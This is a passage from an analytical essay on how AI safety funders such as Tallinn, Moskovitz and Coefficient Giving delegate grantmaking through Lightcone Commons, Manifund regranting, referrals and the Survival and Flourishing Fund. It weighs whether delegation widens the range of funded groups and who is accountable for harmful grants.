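Habryka's tentative list for the first round totaled about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz was listed for about $5 million, and possibly $10 million over the first year. The rest came mostly from two anonymous donors and two existing funds. Moskovitz's participation is notable because Habryka's own organization was among those that lost Good Ventures' support in the 2024 withdrawals. The funders have since settled the first round's grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, and the platform plans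 a new round every three months.

A cautious donor might not expect that splitting bills with another donor can help groups he wouldn't fund himself. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million, Moskovitz has $5 million, and both want to fund the same $3 million of safety research. If Tallinn would otherwise have paid for all of it, Moskovitz's share saves him $1 million, which he can spend on groups that Moskovitz would never support. Moskovitz can truthfully say that none of his own dollars reach those groups, but he has still made the grants easier for Tallinn to afford.

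### Regranting through Manifund

Regranting is simpler. A platform gives each chosen person a budget, and they make grants on their own judgment. Manifund has done this for AI safety since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise $5 million, enough to start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

Manifund's best argument for regranting is that individual grantmakers have diminishing returns. Someone with unusual contacts may know of a few excellent projects, and the first $100,000 they give away could well do more good than the last $100,000 from a professional who has already funded every good idea they know of. Manifund also finds it easier to add regrantors than to hire and manage foundation staff.

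Manifund's favorite success is Timaeus, a research group that received its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if the early grant had bought a share in a startup, that share would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's whole regranting program has spent.

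This shows that regrantors can find good research groups before a large funder does. It is poor evidence that they find different tactics, because the calculation measures a grant's success by later funding from Coefficient Giving. A grant to an excellent campaign that Coefficient Giving would never fund would therefore score zero.

### Referring groups to other donors

Coefficient Giving can also recommend a group to another donor instead of funding it. In the discussion that followed his post at the end of 2024, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would welcome funders who didn't share its priorities or work with it. He thought that more money and a broader mix of strategies made the field healthier and more resilient, and hoped that AI safety would one day have several funders as large as Good Ventures. He added that some groups do better without Good Ventures' money, for example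 because they want donors with no ties to particular AI companies.

He offered no evidence that the mix makes the field healthier, but part of the claim hardly needs any. A group with five equal funders can survive losing one, while a group that gets 80 percent of its budget from a single source probably can't survive losing that source.

Habryka doubted that referrals to other donors make up for what Good Ventures won't fund. Muehlhauser had acknowledged that those donors turn down most recommendations, and Habryka guessed that most of the groups Open Philanthropy liked but Good Ventures wouldn't fund never found the money. He was unsure, and said a success rate of 60 percent wouldn't be very surprising. He also pointed out that the staff consider whether any donor is likely to be interested before they evaluate a group. Groups unlikely to attract a donor may therefore never be referred,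 so any published success rate would overstate how often groups that Good Ventures won't fund find money elsewhere.

Muehlhauser's and Habryka's claims can both be true. If the staff recommend each group to five donors and each donor independently has a 20 percent chance of saying yes, each donor rejects four groups in five, but about two-thirds of the groups get funded. If the donors all make the same choices, only 20 percent do. Muehlhauser wrote that the recommendations often succeed in aggregate, which fits the first case better, but neither he nor Habryka gave a count. Coefficient Giving could settle most of this by publishing how many groups it referred each year and how many got money, with separate figures for outsider groups.

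Good Ventures still supplied roughly four-fifths of the money the organization directed in 2025, so the organization was far from having several funders of equal size.

### Which tactics the money reaches

Delegated money has reached some outsider work. Besides Encode, the 2025 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) include $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI is on the published list, which covers most of that round's recommendations. PauseAI US once ran an appeal on Manifund under the heading "SFF main round did us dirty!", so at least one protest group had hoped for more from the fund.

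Manifund's list of its best regrants contains research groups, a benchmark for dangerous knowledge and ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, but no campaigns. This may be partly because many of the people Manifund says are its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. Someone who finds talented researchers by working at an AI company is poorly placed to find talented organizers, and may not want to fund a protest at their own workplace.

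A single $200,000 regranting budget would cover two-thirds of what PauseAI said it needed to survive for a year. Manifund also lists a request from PauseAI UK for staff salaries, so a regrantor could easily find a protest group to fund, but few regrantors seem to want to.

Referral probably adds the least variety, because the donors all work from the same list of recommendations by Coefficient Giving's staff. They can fund a group that the staff like and Good Ventures won't pay for. But if the staff have wrongly passed over a group, donors won't hear about it unless they find it themselves.

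### Harmful grants and who answers for them

The methods differ in what stands between a bad idea and the money.

| Method | Who picks the groups | Who picks those people | Who can stop a harmful grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators | Tallinn and the fund | Tallinn, at the end |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators and funders | Habryka, or a funder who brings an evaluator | Each funder, for its own money only |
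| Manifund regranting | Regrantors | Manifund and its donors | Mainly the regrantor |
| Referral | Coefficient Giving's staff, then a donor | The staff's employer; donors choose themselves | The staff or the donor |

Referral is the safest option, but it will lose some good groups because both the staff and a donor have to approve. The S-process loses fewer good groups but is riskier, because an evaluator's objection doesn't block a recommendation. Evaluators can object publicly, and in 2025 at least two of them disowned a recommendation of $667,000 to a company called Ovelle Bio, but it stayed on the list. Public objections give other donors useful information, but they wouldn't have undone the harm if the grant had paid for a stunt.

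Evaluators are also short of time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that each evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. Mowshowitz spent much longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Nine minutes may be enough to notice a promising idea, but not to check an organizer's record. Lightcone Commons tries to reduce the workload by letting evaluators ignore fields they don't know, but if only one evaluator knows about campaigns, nobody else will check that person's choices.

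Lightcone Commons lets funders decide how much review its fastest grants get. Funders can approve each grant themselves, have staff go through a checklist, or let the chosen grantor pay immediately. If the project wins funding in the next round, the grantor gets the money back. This encourages grantors to quickly fund projects that the evaluators will probably like, and makes funding an unpopular protest group more expensive because the grantor is less likely to be repaid.

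Donors seldom escape blame by delegating, as Moskovitz found in the Boudin case, and critics would be about as harsh if an evaluator had spent his money on a blockade. A donor is separate from a grant only when the money belongs to somebody else. Longview Philanthropy runs a fund with more than 2,000 individual donors, and one of its grant criteria is whether the group would benefit from showing that it is independent of major funders and industry. Few groups need to show this more than a campaign against an AI company. But the fund also wants a public case for each grant that appeals to a wide range of donors, which a disruptive group would struggle to make.

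Matching gifts fall somewhere in between. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $9.7 million on condition that grantees raised money elsewhere, partly to make them more independent. MIRI was offered $1.4 million of this, which it had to match dollar for dollar. A dominant funder could make the same offer to a lawful campaign group and match only small donations. The funder would still be answerable for its half, but the group could show that thousands of people had given the other half. If people didn't donate, the funder would keep its money and learn something about public demand.

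### Choosing the choosers

A funder that lets other people choose grants still chooses those people, and its preferences can influence the grants through that choice. In the 2025 S-process round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The freedom evaluators ended up with $14 million and the fairness evaluators with $1.8 million, a nearly eightfold difference per person. These totals depended on both Tallinn's trust in the evaluators and the evaluators' own curves, so his trust doesn't explain all of the difference. For 2026, the fund also published Tallinn's guidance on his priorities.

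Lightcone Commons also leaves room for donors' preferences to influence which groups get money. Funders can follow an evaluator and still exclude whole types of organization. Evaluators earn 2 percent of what they direct, or $100,000 on $5 million, so anyone who keeps recommending groups that rich donors dislike will earn less. Most evaluators will probably be too principled to change a ranking over that, but it still affects who finds the work worth doing.

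The same people also appear in several of these programs. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, both evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and signed up for Lightcone Commons in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, joined them. Manifund's *grantmaking ai* describes a separate $1 million round whose reviewers include Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, who both helped make the Timaeus grant as Manifund regrantors. Kidd runs MATS, a research training program that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the new platform, has received money from that fund and from Manifund's regrantors. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and these people argue with each other constantly. But Mowshowitz complains that large regranting organizations "make correlated mistakes", and four programs that draw on one circle could do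 the same.

Delegation does still reduce a funder's control over what gets funded. According to Lightcone Commons, Tallinn's habit of giving latitude to people he respects has led to grants for longevity research and for a campaign to give rivers legal rights. One person or committee would be unlikely to choose both of those along with research on controlling AI. So when a funder delegates, its preferences mostly affect whom it picks to choose the grants, and they have less influence on the grants themselves. How much less depends on how far outside its own circle the funder is willing to look for those people.

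Coefficient Giving could find suitable people through its farm animal program, which has spent a decade working with people who run pressure campaigns and know which demands a company can meet. Giving three of them $200,000 each for lawful campaigns on AI would bring in knowledge that none of the evaluators named above is known for. They would need advice on the technology and a rule requiring them to tell the funder's insider grantees before a campaign begins.

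The funder could then check whether it had given up any control over its choices. Before each delegated grant goes out, its staff could privately record whether they would have made it. If they would have made nine in ten, delegating has saved some staff time but added little variety. If they would have made only three in ten, the funder could follow the other seven for the next few years. Staff could practice on the first-round grants of Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz partly funded.
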